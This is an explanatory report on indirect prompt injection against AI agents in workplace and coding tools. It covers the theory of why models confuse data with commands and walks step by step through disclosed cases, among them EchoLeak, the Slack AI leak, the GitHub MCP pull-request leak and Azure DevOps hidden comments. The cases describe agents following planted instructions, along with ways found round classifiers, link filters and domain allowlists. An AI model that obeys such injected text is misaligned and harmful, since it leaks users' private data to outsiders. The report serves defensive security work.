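# Hijacking AI agents through injected instructions: reported cases in coding and collaboration tools, and their common causes

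## How text that an agent reads can become an order

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. The tools may open files, search a company's messages, run commands or post comments, and the agent usually has the same access as the person or firm that started it. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, divide programmers' assistants into three generations: tools that suggested the next lines of code (2020 to 2022), chat assistants that wrote code on request (2022 to 2024) and agents (since 2024). The third generation includes Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, which read files, run commands and browse the web with little supervision.

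Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker puts instructions in text that the model will process, such as a bug report, web page or chat message, and the model follows them even though the attacker has no authority to give it instructions.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix the login bug in ticket 412. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles such a request, and other agents work in much the same way. The agent first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive: general instructions (the system prompt), a list of available tools, notes on the developer's machine and preferences, and finally the developer's request. Software converts this text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model uses these to produce new tokens,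 which form either a final answer or a request for a tool call. In this case, the model requests a tool call to fetch ticket 412.

The program around the model, not the model itself, fetches the ticket, appends its text to the prompt and runs the model again. The next output may be a request to open a source file, which the program also appends. The outputs after that may be an edit and then a test run. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call, and Bolin notes that this may come after hundreds of calls. Earlier text stays in the prompt unless the agent replaces it with a summary because space is running out.

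Suppose ticket 412 contains a comment from a stranger, asking whoever handles the ticket to open a file of passwords and paste its contents below. A human developer would notice that the comment came from a stranger and question it. In the prompt, the comment is a few more lines of text after the developer's request, and the model's next output depends on all of that text. If the model outputs a request to open the password file, the program may carry it out like any other request.

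Model-readable content is everything that reaches the model as text, including messages, tickets, code, web pages and tool output. Untrusted content is the part that someone other than the agent's user or operator could have written. Even the least capable attacker Maloyan and Namiot consider, who has no access to anything private, can write it by opening issues, proposing code changes, leaving comments and publishing web pages.

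### A single sequence of tokens

Developers label the parts of a prompt. In OpenAI's interface, each item has a role, and Bolin lists the roles in descending order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Tool output is labelled too. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) states the rule behind this label, which is that a model may use outside content as information but should never follow it as a command. However, the labels are themselves tokens in the same sequence as the content. Training teaches a model to give them weight, but nothing stops it from following an instruction that appears in outside content.

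Ye and colleagues measured how much role labels affect the way a model interprets text. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels in turn, then trained simple classifiers to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then applied the classifiers to text whose style didn't match its label, and found that style had more influence. Text that sounded like a user's request registered mostly as user text even when it was labeled as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. The method requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot repeat it on closed commercial models.

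Could better training close the gap? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot do so completely. Their starting point is a standard result in statistics. Imagine a perfect detector that examines the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to decide whether the piece came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely, its lowest possible error rate is

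error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap at all). At a TV of 0.9 the best possible detector still errs one time in twenty. The error disappears only at 1, and a model of the usual design turns the same word into the same starting vector whoever wrote it.

The overlap is certain for those starting vectors. But a model chooses its tool calls from later representations, which also reflect each word's context, and the preprint assumes an overlap there without proving it. It gives a reason to distrust guarantees, but doesn't estimate how often a given model will fail. It also exempts designs in which a separate program outside the model decides which tool calls to allow.

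### Attacks by the user and attacks on the user

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would stop translating a passage if the passage contained an instruction to write something else. A warning in the prompt that the passage might contain tricks did not prevent this. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" and treated the problem as a security flaw, because developers were already building products by joining users' text to their own instructions. (A Twitter user had used the phrase that May, and the company Preamble had reported the flaw to OpenAI in the same month.) Within days, people on Twitter were using the technique to make a recruitment firm's bot post absurd replies.

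These were direct attacks, in which the user typed the instructions into the program, and the embarrassment fell mainly on the firm that ran it. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which someone other than the user supplied the instructions. They planted text in sources that a model would later retrieve, and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications built with GPT-4. The Bing Chat sidebar in the Edge browser could read the page a user had open, and instructions on that page worked even when the user couldn't see them.

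Greshake and colleagues named this indirect prompt injection. In this report, an "injected instruction" is text that an outsider places in content the agent reads, and that the agent follows as if its user had written it. The victim is the user, who has asked for something harmless, such as a summary or a bug fix. The attacker never accesses the user's account. In early 2023, the paper also described, as a future risk, an assistant that reads an e-mail containing instructions, looks up private data and sends it away.

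### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison took the word "injection" from SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a program builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can turn a search for a name into a command to delete a table. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text only as a value for the blank, even if it contains SQL.

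Willison at first hoped that language models could have the same arrangement, with one field for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had two such fields and still followed instructions in the data field. Four days after his first post, Willison admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he considered the two-field solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the model architecture of the time.

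The UK's National Cyber Security Centre came to a similar view in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, explains that a database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the boundary between them, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Text entered in separate fields reaches the model as one sequence. He considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads experienced engineers to expect a similar fix. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare, but he thinks prompt injection may never decline in the same way.

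Pant and colleagues prefer to compare prompt injection with buffer overflows, in which input data spills over in memory and the machine runs it as code. Containing those took roughly three decades of layered measures in hardware, operating systems and programming languages. David C counts buffer overflows among the flaws that engineers can cure, because a processor, too, can keep code and data apart. They differ less on the remedy, since both want the firm limits placed outside the model.

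### What an agent may do without asking

How much damage an injected instruction does depends on the agent's tool permissions: whether it may read, write, run commands, use the network or use stored credentials on its own. Many of these permissions are granted through access tokens (unrelated to the text tokens above), which are digital keys that let their holder act on a service with set rights. A token may give access to one project or to every project its owner can see. The service checks the token but cannot detect whether the request came from the owner's wishes or a stranger's comment. Maloyan and Namiot give the example of a connector for the code platform GitHub that requires no confirmation for individual files once the token covers a repository.

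With an approval prompt, the agent asks a person before it runs a command or sends a message, although users can often turn these prompts off for whole classes of action. Codex implements part of this control as text given to the model. Bolin describes a message, placed before the user's request, that states the limits on file and network access and tells the model when to ask for approval. A limit stated only in the prompt depends on the model following it, while one enforced by the surrounding program holds whatever the model outputs.

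Connectors link an agent to outside services such as a ticket tracker or a chat archive. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that a developer exposes data through an MCP server, and an AI application connects to it as a client. DataNorth's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) in short* dates the launch to November 2024 and lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and AWS as current supporters. Each new connector can expose an agent to untrusted content and give it new powers at the same time. An agent's own safeguards do not always cover the connector. The Codex sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, applies only to Codex's own command tool, and according to Bolin, MCP tools must enforce their own guardrails.

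Some agents start with no user present, as part of automated workflows that a code platform runs in response to events. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for these workflows, the event can be a new issue or a pull request (a proposed change to the code), and teams use the workflows to have an agent sort bug reports or review code. On many public projects, anyone with an account can open an issue, so a stranger may be able to start the agent and write the text it reads. The workflow runs with the project's credentials, and nobody is there to answer an approval prompt.

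To leak data, the agent also needs an outlet, such as a link, an image request, a public comment or a network call. An agent that can access private data, reads untrusted content and has an outlet meets the risk test known as the lethal trifecta.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers have an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The same thing can happen to an office assistant who holds the key to the personnel files and works through the director's in-tray. A visitor without a key slips a note into the tray, asking for the salary list by post. The assistant mistakes it for one of the director's notes and sends the list.

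The original "confused deputy" was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a story he calls nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept statistics. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy's explanation is that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. His remedy was to give it a separate key for each job, so that it could write debugging output only where the user was allowed to write.

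David C applies the term to language models but notes that, while engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, a language model is "inherently confusable". In the compiler, one piece of code wrote statistics and another wrote debugging output, so a programmer could give each the right permission. But a model's tool call comes out of the whole prompt, with no reliable record of whose text caused it. David C therefore recommends judging the danger by assuming that a successful injection can do whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

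### What counts as a case, and how good the evidence is

Here, a case means that an outsider put instructions where an agent in a real product would read them, to make the agent act with someone else's access. This excludes users who persuade their own chatbot to break its rules and agents that delete the wrong database by accident. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which collects agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, includes such accidents but leaves out attacks on research prototypes.

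The evidence for a case falls into one of three grades:

- **Demonstrated:** researchers made the attack work on a real product, in a test.
- **Attempted:** somebody aimed the attack at people who had not agreed to a test, but nobody has confirmed harm.
- **Harm to real victims:** the attack exposed their data, changed their systems or ran code on their machines.

"In the wild" covers both attempts and harm to real victims. Wang and colleagues group incidents in a similar way. Of the 199 that met their criteria, 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on shipped products, 72 had caused harm in the wild, 28 came from vendors' own evaluations and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports. The 72 include accidents of every kind, not just injections. News stories also need checking. When the team compared 253 collected records with company statements, advisories and other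 detailed sources, it corrected 76 and found that 2 conflicted with those sources. Language-model agents did most of that work, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

Public advisories also give a flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, and a CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score. The score rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10, mainly by how easily an attacker can exploit it and what the attacker gains. Neither label is evidence of harm, since a flaw can score above 9 without anyone having used it against a victim. A flaw may also have no CVE number, because a vendor can repair a hosted service without requesting one.

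## Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot: private data leaked through workplace search

An injected instruction can do damage even when the assistant has little power. Slack AI in 2024 and Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2025 searched a company's messages and files to answer employees' questions. Researchers showed that an outsider's text could make each of them pass private data to an attacker's server, even though neither assistant ran a command, changed a setting or sent an e-mail in the attacks. Both attacks were demonstrations, and neither company reported any victims.

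Both products rely on retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, a search component looks through everything the employee may read and picks the passages that seem most relevant. The program adds those passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. This lets the model answer questions about company business that was never in its training data, but the employee doesn't choose which passages go into the prompt.

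### A message in a public Slack channel

Slack is a chat service that divides a company's conversations into channels. Anyone in the company's workspace can read public channels, but only members of a private channel can read it. Slack AI answers questions using messages from both. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a report by the security firm PromptArmor, describes how an attacker could use a public channel to steal data from a private one.

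In the demonstration, a developer kept an API key, a password that programs use to log in to a service, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker had an ordinary account in the same workspace and could not open that channel. He created a public channel, also with no other members, and posted a message there that mentioned the key by name and gave instructions for answering questions about it.

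Later the developer asked Slack AI for her key. Slack AI also searches public channels that the user has never joined, so it found both her message and the attacker's and put them into the prompt. Its answer looked like a loading error with a link for logging in again. The link led to the attacker's website, and Slack AI had put the key in the link's address. When the developer clicked it, her browser requested that address, and the attacker could read the key in his website's log.

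The developer would have had trouble tracing the leak. Slack AI is supposed to cite every message it uses, but it cited only her private one, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, Slack AI was asked to summarize a manager's messages and produced a phishing link, this time with a citation to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that Slack AI's citations were partly a matter of chance. It also believed that an attacker could collect secrets without knowing what they were, although the instruction in its demonstration named the key.

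PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August 2024. Five days later Slack called the evidence insufficient. Slack wrote that the information in one of PromptArmor's videos came from a public channel, and that letting any workspace member search public channels was "intended behavior". The attacker's message was in a public channel, but the key came from a private one, which Slack did not address in its reply.

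PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement on 21 August, Slack (2024) said that someone with an account in the workspace could phish users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances". It said it had no evidence at that time of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack did not explain what the patch changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it altered the search, the handling of retrieved text or the display of links.

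On the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI also began to use uploaded files and documents from connected services such as Google Drive. Until then, an attacker needed an account in the workspace. After the change, an attacker might not need one, because an employee could download a PDF containing instructions in white text and upload it to Slack without noticing them. PromptArmor thought this attack was very likely to work, but it had finished testing before the change and did not try it. Administrators could exclude files from Slack AI's answers, and PromptArmor advised them to do so.

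### An e-mail that got past Copilot's safeguards

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. To answer a question, it can search an employee's mailbox, files and chat history, along with the company's internal websites. Outsiders can't use it, but they can add text to the mailbox by sending the employee an e-mail.

Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, found a way to steal data with such an e-mail and named the flaw EchoLeak. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the team spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim's own account of the attack.

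The e-mail first had to reach the model. Search components of this kind often match questions to stored passages by meaning, so a short e-mail on one subject would come up only for questions about that subject. Aim's e-mail was long and covered many routine matters, such as leave and the induction of new staff. In Aim's tests, Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics.

"Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't need to open the e-mail or click on anything, not that the victim does nothing. In Ravia's account, the attack starts when an employee asks Copilot a question and the search returns the e-mail, although Goldman writes that Copilot scans a user's e-mails in the background.

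Microsoft used a classifier, a model trained to recognise injected instructions, to keep them from reaching Copilot. Aim got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the employee and not mentioning AI. Such a message is hard to pick out because ordinary office e-mail is full of requests to the reader. Ravia adds that developers have few realistic attack examples for training a classifier.

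**The link filter.** Copilot could not send e-mail by itself, so Aim used the answer on the employee's screen to leak data. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the chat window turns into headings, links and images. As in Slack, clicking a link with private data in its address would send that data to an outside website. Microsoft's filter removed links to outside websites before the employee saw them, but it missed some of the ways to write a link in Markdown.

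When a browser displays a page, it automatically requests each image from the image's address. Images could get through the same gap in the filter as links, so Aim had Copilot include an image whose address contained the private data. This way, the user didn't have to click anything.

At this point the browser blocked the attack, because the Copilot page's content security policy let it load images only from a list of approved domains, and the attacker's domain wasn't on the list. Many of Microsoft's own domains were, so Aim searched them for a service that would fetch any address on request. It found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A similar service in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, worked without an invitation. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then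 requested the attacker's address, which contained the private data.

The e-mail also contained an instruction not to cite it, and Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public documents, Reddy and Gujral (2025) observe that the most alarming thing the employee would have seen was a broken image.

The attack could leak anything in the model's prompt, including earlier parts of the conversation, files that Copilot had retrieved, and the names of the user and the company. The attacker had limited control over which files Copilot retrieved, because that depended on what the employee asked.

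### Dates, scores and affected customers

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May. He considered five months a very long time for such a repair and said Aim had needed time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain the flaw. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711.

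Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that both records describe an attack that works over a network and requires no account and no action by the user.

In a statement to Goldman, Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting the issue "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted", but did not explain how it had checked that no customers were affected. GCVE's public copy of the flaw's record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes a 14 June 2025 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which lists no exploitation. Customers would have struggled to check for themselves whether they had been affected, because the browser's request went to Teams, a Microsoft service they used every day.

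Aim gave conflicting answers on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's *EchoLeak* says in its Q&A that companies can configure Copilot to ignore external e-mails. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced such options, which may explain the difference.

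### Permission to read and power to write

Both attacks worked within the users' read permissions. The developer was allowed to read her private channel and every public one, and the Copilot user was allowed to read the e-mail and the internal files. The search checks whether the user may read a text before adding it to the prompt, but these attacks depended on who could have written it. A private note with one author and one reader ended up in the prompt beside a stranger's message, and the model wrote a single answer from both.

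Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that an instruction from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. This is in effect a confused deputy problem. In a blog post named after Ravia's report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) treats EchoLeak as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. The general pattern was old, but in earlier demonstrations the user had to point the assistant to the attacker's text, or the attacker could extract only certain kinds of data. Ravia claims EchoLeak is new because it has neither limit.

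The attacks also depended on how the employee's browser handles links and images in an answer. Each contains a web address, which can hold a password or a few lines of text. The browser sends that text when it requests the address, so the model doesn't need permission to use the network.

The Slack leak required a click, so a user might notice the unfamiliar address and stop the leak by leaving the link alone. An EchoLeak victim would have had no such chance. The technical difference is small, though, because Aim removed the need for a click mainly by replacing a link with an image.

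In a chat program, a link can leak data even if no one clicks it. Slack and Discord fetch posted links to show a title and preview image. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Willison (2024) explains that if a chatbot posts a link with private data in its address, the preview can send that data to the attacker. He cites researcher Johann Rehberger, who notes that developers can turn off previews for messages their apps post in Slack.

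Other leaks do not pass through the user's screen. In ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, researchers hid instructions in an e-mail to a Gmail account that the agent could read. The agent itself then sent data from the inbox to the attacker's web address, and the researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated tests. Because the request came from the provider's servers, the victim's employer might find no trace of it on its own computers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

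### Approval prompts that came too late

Researchers found similar leaks in other workplace tools in 2026, including some that asked for the user's approval. Notion, a program for shared documents, has an assistant that can edit them. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a demonstration in which a user uploaded a job applicant's CV containing hidden instructions, then asked the assistant to update a hiring document. The assistant inserted an image whose address contained the document's text, including salary expectations and comments on candidates. Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside website, but it had already saved the edit and the browser had requested the image, which sent the text to that website regardless of the user's answer.

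The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) reports that Notion had strengthened its detection of injected instructions in September 2025, after an earlier demonstration, and said it now caught more of those hidden in attachments. PromptArmor did not focus on bypassing the scanner for uploaded documents, because an attacker could also place instructions on a web page or in another source that Notion did not seem to scan.

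PromptArmor reported the Notion flaw on 24 December 2025. HackerOne, which handles vulnerability reports for other companies, closed the report five days later as "Not Applicable", before it had reached Notion's own team. PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026, and Notion had a fix in place that night. Slack had also fixed its flaw within a day of publication.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that can act across Microsoft 365, asked for approval before most sensitive actions, but not before sending its own user an e-mail or Teams message. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork exfiltrates files* demonstrates an attack using instructions injected through a skill, a package of instructions that extends what the agent can do. The injected instructions led the agent to send its user a message containing an outside image. When the user opened the message, data leaked. Willison,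 who wrote about the attack in May 2026, notes that OneDrive can create download links that work without a login. An attacker who obtained such a link could download the whole file.

### Allowed domains that pass data on

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) documents another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot step by step. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's website. The link's address contained text that Copilot's search page treated as the user's request, so the attacker didn't need to plant anything in the mailbox. The text instructed Copilot to find an e-mail and put its subject line, which can contain a login code, into the address of an image.

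Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless plain text, but it ran only once the answer was complete. Copilot displays an answer as it writes it, so the browser requested the image before the safeguard ran. The content security policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose image search fetches pictures from any address a user supplies. Bing then requested the image from the attacker's server, much as Teams had in EchoLeak. Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. It had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis published on 15 June.

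Willison describes similar flaws in two other companies' lists of allowed domains. The e-mail program Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, so an injected instruction in one e-mail could make its assistant submit text from dozens of others to an attacker's form. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, still had an expired domain on the list for its Agentforce assistant. Researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and received data about sales contacts there. To judge whether a domain is safe, a company has to know who owns it and what every service on it does with a request.

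Anthropic tried a stricter rule in its Claude chatbot, which could open only addresses that the user had typed or that a web search had returned. This stopped the model from composing an address out of private data. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a website where the model spelled out private details by choosing which links to follow, and he obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way. Willison reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had removed Claude's ability to follow such links.

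### ReLeak: Copilot again, 18 months later

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the researchers behind EchoLeak continued testing Copilot under the name Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three new ways to steal data from Copilot without a click from the user. As in EchoLeak, the attacker sent an e-mail containing instructions, which Copilot followed when it later processed the e-mail for an ordinary request. The team used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts.

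Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains how the data left in each case:

- **Images:** Copilot put the data into the address of an image, and Bing passed it on to the attacker's server.
- **Generated files:** Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that contained an address with the data in it. Microsoft's background systems then visited the address. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that this could happen after the chat had ended.
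- **Code:** Copilot ran a program that sent the data out directly. It ran in a sandbox that, according to Microsoft's documentation, blocked outgoing traffic.

Microsoft's injection classifier did not stop these attacks, just as it had not stopped EchoLeak. The leak through Bing is particularly awkward for Microsoft because Cato reported its three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak. The other two leaks did not depend on how the chat window displayed an answer, so even a perfect filter for links and images would not have prevented them.

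Cato, like PromptArmor and Varonis, sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in calling progress too slow. But Microsoft patched the flaws, which confirms that they existed. Microsoft published an entry for the sandbox flaw with a score of 8.6, but the public entries for the other two were still empty when Infosecurity Magazine reported on the flaws. Cato knew of no affected customers.

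| Demonstration | Where the attacker's text was | What the victim did | How the data left | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Public channel | Asked a question and clicked a link | Link in the answer | 14 August 2024 | 20 August 2024 |
| EchoLeak | E-mail | Asked a question | Image, through Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Notion AI | Uploaded CV | Asked for an edit | Image in the document | 24 December 2025 | 7 January 2026 |
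| SearchLeak | Address of a link | Clicked the link | Image, through Bing | Before June 2026 | By 15 June 2026 |
| ReLeak | E-mail | Made an ordinary request | Image through Bing, generated file or code | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 |

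## GitHub, Azure DevOps and ServiceNow: tickets read with another person's access

Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked private data mainly through links and images. Attackers have an easier way to get private data from agents that handle software projects or help-desk requests, because these agents can often write to shared systems. An injected instruction can make such an agent copy private text to a page the attacker can already open.

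Researchers demonstrated this kind of attack on three products between May 2025 and July 2026. Each time, someone with little or no access wrote a ticket, and an agent working for someone with more access read it. A "ticket" here is any report or request that people file for others to deal with, such as an issue or pull request on a code platform or an incident report to an IT department. The researchers used test set-ups, and none reported a real victim.

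### GitHub: a public issue and private repositories

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and their history. Many developers keep public and private repositories under one account, and strangers can open issues in the public ones. GitHub's official MCP connector lets an agent read issues and files and propose changes to code. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the connector works through the user's account, so the agent can also access private material.

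*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published by the Zurich security firm Invariant Labs, describes an attack by the firm's Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner. They used an account with several private repositories and a public one for a Pac-Man game. In the public repository, they opened an issue containing instructions for an agent. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues.

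The agent read the issue and followed the instructions. It opened the private repositories, collected details about the owner and put them into a pull request for the game. Since the game's repository was public, anyone could read the names of the owner's private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The owner had asked only for a look at public issues, which people can read without logging in. The access token allowed far more:

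| Action | Did the task need it? | Did the token allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read issues in the public repository | Yes | Yes |
| Read the public repository's code | Perhaps, to check a bug report | Yes |
| Read the owner's private repositories | No | Yes |
| Open a pull request in the public repository | No | Yes |

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so a careful owner would have had several chances to stop the leak. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers suspect that many users choose "always allow" instead, though they gave no figures.

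A commenter in *GitHub MCP exploited*, a forum thread about the attack, pointed out that GitHub already offered tokens limited to a single repository. With a token for the game's repository alone, the agent could not have opened anything private. The objection is fair, and whoever chose the token is partly responsible. But a developer who works on several projects in a day would need to keep switching tokens, and the easiest way to avoid that is to issue one that covers everything.

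Invariant Labs also recommends limiting an agent's access to the repositories it needs, but considers ordinary token permissions too rigid for many uses. It proposes using a separate program to restrict the agent to one repository per session. The token can still grant access to many repositories, but the demonstrated attack would have failed when the agent tried to open the first private one. An injected instruction could still do damage within the one repository, for example by proposing a harmful change to its code. Invariant makes the software that enforces this rule, so it has an interest in recommending the rule.

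### Why a patch to the connector was not enough

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner found no mistake in the connector's code. The connector returned the issue when the agent requested it, then fetched files and opened a pull request, both of which the token allowed. Each action is useful on its own. The harm came from combining them, because a stranger's text led the agent to read private files and put their contents on a public page. Invariant calls such a sequence a "toxic agent flow" and found this one with an automated scanner.

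The attack therefore works with tools that nobody has tampered with. It also needs only one connector, since GitHub's supplies all three parts of the lethal trifecta, as Willison observes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

Anthropic publishes a connector for Git, the program that developers use to track versions of their files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*, the security firm Cyata found that this connector did not properly check file paths. Even if a user had set it up for one repository, an injected instruction could direct it to any folder on the computer. The connector also passed unchecked options to Git, which allowed an attacker to overwrite or delete files. If the user also had a second connector that could write files, the attacker could use the two together to run code.

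In that case the connector broke a limit the user had set, and programmers could fix it by adding the missing checks. Anthropic accepted the reports in September 2025 and released fixes in December, and the three flaws have CVE numbers. GitHub's connector had broken no limit, so there was no such check to add. Invariant concluded that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by patching its server.

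That conclusion is slightly too strong. GitHub's server cannot determine whether a user wanted a particular pull request, but the maker of a connector can give it narrower default permissions or mark text that outsiders wrote. These measures can make an attack harder but don't remove the weakness.

### GitHub's own agents

GitHub later offered agents of its own, and researchers attacked them in much the same way. With GitHub Agentic Workflows, a team describes a workflow in ordinary language and an agent based on Claude or GitHub Copilot carries it out. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) demonstrates an attack on a workflow that started whenever an issue was assigned to someone. The agent could post comments and read the organisation's other repositories, public and private.

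In the organisation's public repository, Levi, a researcher at Noma Security, opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. Another automated step assigned the issue, and the agent then fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment. Levi got around GitHub's safeguards against this kind of leak by testing variations of the wording.

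A token limited to the public repository would have prevented this leak too. The broad access is harder to notice here because it belongs to a workflow that somebody configured once, perhaps months earlier.

The security firm Orca demonstrated another attack through an issue, on GitHub Codespaces, which gives developers ready-made workspaces online. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) explains that when a developer opened a workspace from an issue, Copilot automatically received the issue's description as a prompt. Orca's instructions in the description led Copilot to send the workspace's access token to an outside server. This went further than the attacks by Invariant and Levi, which each obtained some private text, because an attacker with the token could act on the repository, and even take control of it, without further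 help from the agent. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has patched the flaw.

Orca's attack could also hide the instructions from the developer in an HTML comment, a note in a page's source that browsers do not display. Software that fetches the source, including an agent's connector, still receives the comment. Microsoft researchers have described an unknown person trying the same method on an agent that automatically handled new issues in a copy of a large documentation project. They believed the person was using the copy to find out which instructions worked.

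### Azure DevOps: a description that the reviewer could not see

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for companies that develop software. It stores code, tracks work items, hosts internal wikis and runs pipelines, which are automated jobs that build and test programs. A company usually divides all this into projects, each with its own members. When Microsoft previewed an MCP connector for the service in 2025, it assured customers that their data would stay securely within their own environment.

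The security firm Manifold published its attack on this connector in July 2026. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes the steps. An attacker who contributed to one project and had no access to another opened a normal-looking pull request, with instructions in an HTML comment in its description. A reviewer who belonged to both projects then asked a coding agent to review the change.

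The connector passed the full description to the agent, including the part the reviewer could not see. The agent started a pipeline in the other project, read a confidential wiki page there and posted the page as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker could read it. The result was the same with both Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Manifold says an attacker could also have reached source code and stored secrets.

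Microsoft's assurance held because the data never left the company's Azure DevOps account, but it did not prevent a leak from one project to another. The agent was a confused deputy, carrying out an attacker's instructions with the reviewer's legitimate permissions. Underhill (2026) notes in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that the activity looked authorised because every action used those permissions.

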